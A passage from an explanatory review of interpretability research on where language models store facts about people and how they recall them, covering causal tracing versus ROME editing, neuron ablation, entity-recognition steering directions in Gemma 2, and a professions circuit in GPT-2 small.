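The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in this score. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised the figure to 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects tended to be slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). Tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers editing methods usually change, but edits within those layers still succeeded.

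One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening the true fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Using only the tracing effect at the subject's last token did not change the conclusion.

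The two sets of findings are compatible, partly because tracing measures where information about the answer is present as the model processes a prompt, whereas editing measures where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so a change in one layer can override what another has added. Suppose the MLP in layer 5 raises the logit of "physics" by 4. An edit that makes layer 12 raise the logit of "medicine" by 8 changes the answer, although layer 5 still contributes the original fact.

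A probe could show the difference. In this example, a probe for "physicist" at layer 10 would give Pierre Curie the same score before and after the edit, because a change at layer 12 cannot affect layer 10. The model's output would give his field as medicine, but his real field could still be read from the layer 10 activations at his name.

Meng and colleagues compared averages and found that tracing effects and editing success peak in roughly the same layers. Hase and colleagues instead asked whether differences in tracing results between individual facts predict differences in editing success. The averages can peak in the same layers even if tracing results for individual facts don't predict how well editing works.

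Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that training happens to use some of them. Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture about the middle MLP layers, citing evidence that changing the order of a transformer's layers has little effect. Hase and colleagues are less certain, because other evidence suggests that swapping layers arbitrarily does serious damage, which would be odd if it hardly mattered where information entered the residual stream. So if editing a person's occupation worked at the layer with the best probe score, that would be weak evidence that the occupation was stored there, because the same edit might also work ten layers later.

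### How the components change during training

The parts of a model that help produce a fact can also change as it trains. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed factual recall through 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and compared them with the finished model. They worked backwards from each output token to find the attention heads and MLP layers that contributed more than a set amount.

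The number of contributing heads rose from 113 to 423, out of 1,024. Early in training, most of them contributed to all kinds of tokens. Later, more heads contributed only to answers, and some only to the answers for particular facts. These fact-specific heads changed the most. Only about 20% of the heads that were fact-specific in either the last snapshot or the finished model were fact-specific in both, though the two are far apart in training (838 billion and 2.7 trillion tokens). MLP layers kept their roles more consistently.

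Only 12 of the facts have a person as their subject, such as Kobe Bryant or Roger Federer, and all 12 are about which sport that person plays. In three other relations the answer is a person, such as the director of a film. The model reached 80% accuracy on those three relations after about 293 billion tokens, compared with 104 billion for the remaining relations, which include sport but mostly have places as answers. The researchers suggest that names are harder because the training data contains many more well-known people than well-known places. If the number of plausible answers determines the difficulty, a person's occupation should be easier to learn than the name of a film's director, since there are far fewer common occupations than directors.

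Hakimi and colleagues traced contributions without removing any component, so their results do not show that the answer depended on a given head. But the results are a reason not to assume that an intervention would have the same effect on different snapshots. A fact could still come from the name after different heads have taken over copying it.

### Removing single neurons

Meng and colleagues intervened on whole activations and layers, while Gurnee and colleagues intervened on individual neurons that their probes had linked to facts about people. They gave the model few-shot prompts, in which a few solved examples come before the question, and had it classify people by gender, by occupation and by whether they were alive. They then removed single neurons to see whether the model did worse. This had a very limited effect, which they report briefly among their negative results without giving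 figures.

They offer two explanations. Earlier layers may have already computed the fact, so the neuron responds to it without supplying it. Alternatively, several neurons may carry the same information, so the model can do without any one of them.

How they measured the effect may also have mattered, because an experiment that counted only right and wrong answers could miss most of a fall in the probability of the right answer. If the correct occupation leads its only rival by 5 logits and a neuron contributes 1 of those 5, removing the neuron lowers the probability from 99.3% to 98.2%, and the classification stays the same. When Google DeepMind's team removed the baseball neuron, the rise in loss meant that the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the right answer for baseball players fell from 85% to 75%.

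Single neurons also tend to matter less in larger models. In the same study, Gurnee and colleagues removed neurons that respond to French text. This raised the loss on French by 8% in the 70-million-parameter Pythia but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter version, which has about 43 times as many neurons. The Obama neuron that Yona and colleagues studied had a much larger effect, but they reversed its output instead of removing it.

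To separate the two explanations, one would have to remove the neurons together. The table shows what each predicts if it is the whole story:

| Experiment | Earlier layers computed the occupation | Several neurons carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one responding neuron | Little change | Little change |
| Remove all responding neurons in that layer and later ones | Little change | Large drop |
| Probe the residual stream just before that layer | Occupation is already readable | Occupation is less readable, unless some of these neurons are in earlier layers |

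Suppose a model's answer has a lead of 5 logits, and 20 neurons each contribute 0.25 of it. Removing one neuron reduces the lead to 4.75, which doesn't change the answer, while removing all 20 reduces it to zero. But if the neurons only respond to an occupation that is already in the residual stream, later layers can still read it there after all 20 are removed.

Removing many neurons can also damage the model in ways unrelated to occupation. The experiment would therefore need a comparison in which equally active neurons, chosen at random, are removed, and a check that the model still answers unrelated questions. Removing the earlier MLP layers would be less informative because those layers also help combine the tokens of the name, so we would expect the model to do worse under either explanation.

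Both explanations can be true, because several neurons in early layers may supply the occupation while others in later layers respond to it. A sparse probe could select either kind, since both would predict the label.

### Directions for known and unknown people

The model may not always use the occupation, even when it is available at a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) reports directions at the last token of a name that indicate whether the model recognises the person or thing, and that affect how much information later layers take from that token.

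They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for their attributes. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped everything in between. They then recorded which sparse autoencoder units were active at the last token of each name, and gave each unit $j$ a score:

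$$s_j = (\text{share of known entities with unit } j \text{ active}) - (\text{share of unknown entities with unit } j \text{ active})$$

The general unit for known entities was the one with the highest minimum score across the four types. The unit for unknown entities was chosen the same way, with the sign reversed. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The unit for unknown entities is active for the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and for Wilson Brown, an invented player.

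To test whether the model uses these units, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a unit's direction $d$ to the residual stream, a method called steering:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

The steering was applied at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the question. The smaller Gemma 2 chat model already declined to answer some questions about unknown entities. Steering towards "unknown" made it decline almost all of them, and it then even answered that it could not give LeBron James's birthplace. Steering towards "known" reduced refusals slightly. Asked for the birth date of Wilson Brown, an invented person, the steered model made up a date and called him a professional baseball player, although the question had called him only a "player".

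The researchers also changed the weights so that no layer could write to the "unknown" direction. Refusals about unknown entities fell sharply. This is stronger evidence that the model normally uses the direction, because the test removes the direction instead of adding it. The results were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The directions seem to work partly through attention. In the smaller Gemma 2, two heads that copy attributes to the end of the prompt attended more to the last token of known names than to that of unknown ones. Steering towards "unknown" lowered their attention even to known names, and steering towards "known" raised it. A head's output from a name is proportional to its attention weight on that name, so if the weight falls from 0.6 to 0.2 (invented figures), the head passes on a third as much information about the person, regardless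 of what a probe can read at the name.

Steering could also reduce information about occupation by shrinking the whole original activation. The researchers added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream. If such a vector is at right angles to the existing activation, the sum is $\sqrt{1 + 2^2} \approx 2.2$ times as long as before. Each layer normalises its input, so the original activation, including any information about occupation, shrinks to about 45% of its former size. Random vectors of the same length should cause the same shrinkage, so the researchers also steered with random directions.

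The directions indicate whether the model recognizes an entity, and they work for films and cities as well as people, so they do not encode an occupation. They do suggest how a probe could read an occupation that the model does not use. If a model has learned a little about an obscure politician, a probe might detect "politician" at her name while the "unknown" direction keeps later attention heads from copying it, and the model would then respond that it does not know who she is.

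### A circuit for professions

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes professions among 12 tasks for finding circuits, the sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. One prompt is "From an early age, Hegel aspired to become a", and the right answer is "philosopher". Each prompt is paired with one about a different person, in this case Columbus, for whom the answer is "sailor". No other words in the prompts reveal the profession, so the difference between the two answers has to come from the name and what the model has learned.

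The researchers calculated how much a small change in each weight would change the model's error on each prompt. They averaged this over five rewordings and looked for patterns that recurred across 100 examples. They used the results to rank the model's attention heads and MLP matrices. The main analysis used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers.

The study identified one head near the end of the model as specific to professions, with a statistically clear but tiny measured effect. Keeping only the part of the residual stream associated with this head increased the correct answer's lead by 0.05 logits, compared with 1.11 for a set of nine components that helped with all 12 tasks. A component that raised the lead by 0.59 and 0.82 on two tasks about countries lowered it by 0.11 for professions. The study groups professions with two tasks about gender rather than with the country facts.

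These figures need some caution because the key to the results table expands "PP" as "Person-Pronoun". None of the 12 tasks has that name, and the other 11 have their own columns, so the PP column almost certainly refers to professions. If it does, the results suggest that GPT-2 small does not have one mechanism for all facts about a person. The grouping of professions with gender might mean that the model relies partly on clues in first names, but the study does not test this.

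The method also does not identify the final name token as the source, because it ranks weights, which the model applies at every token. The test of the rankings changed only attention heads, so it does not show whether MLP layers look up the profession at the last token of "Hegel".

Pairs of prompts like these would suit a more direct test of an occupation probe. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the activations at the last tokens of "Hegel" and "Columbus", and let $w$ contain the weights of a probe for "philosopher". An experimenter could replace Hegel's activation with

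$$h' = h_1 + \frac{w \cdot h_2 - w \cdot h_1}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which gives him Columbus's probe score and leaves everything at right angles to $w$ unchanged. If "philosopher" then becomes much less likely, and an equally large change in a random direction has no such effect, the model's answer depends on the direction that the probe found. If only replacing the whole activation changes the answer, the model uses other information at the name. If even that has little effect, it may have taken what it needs from an earlier token of the name, or from an earlier layer before the replacement.
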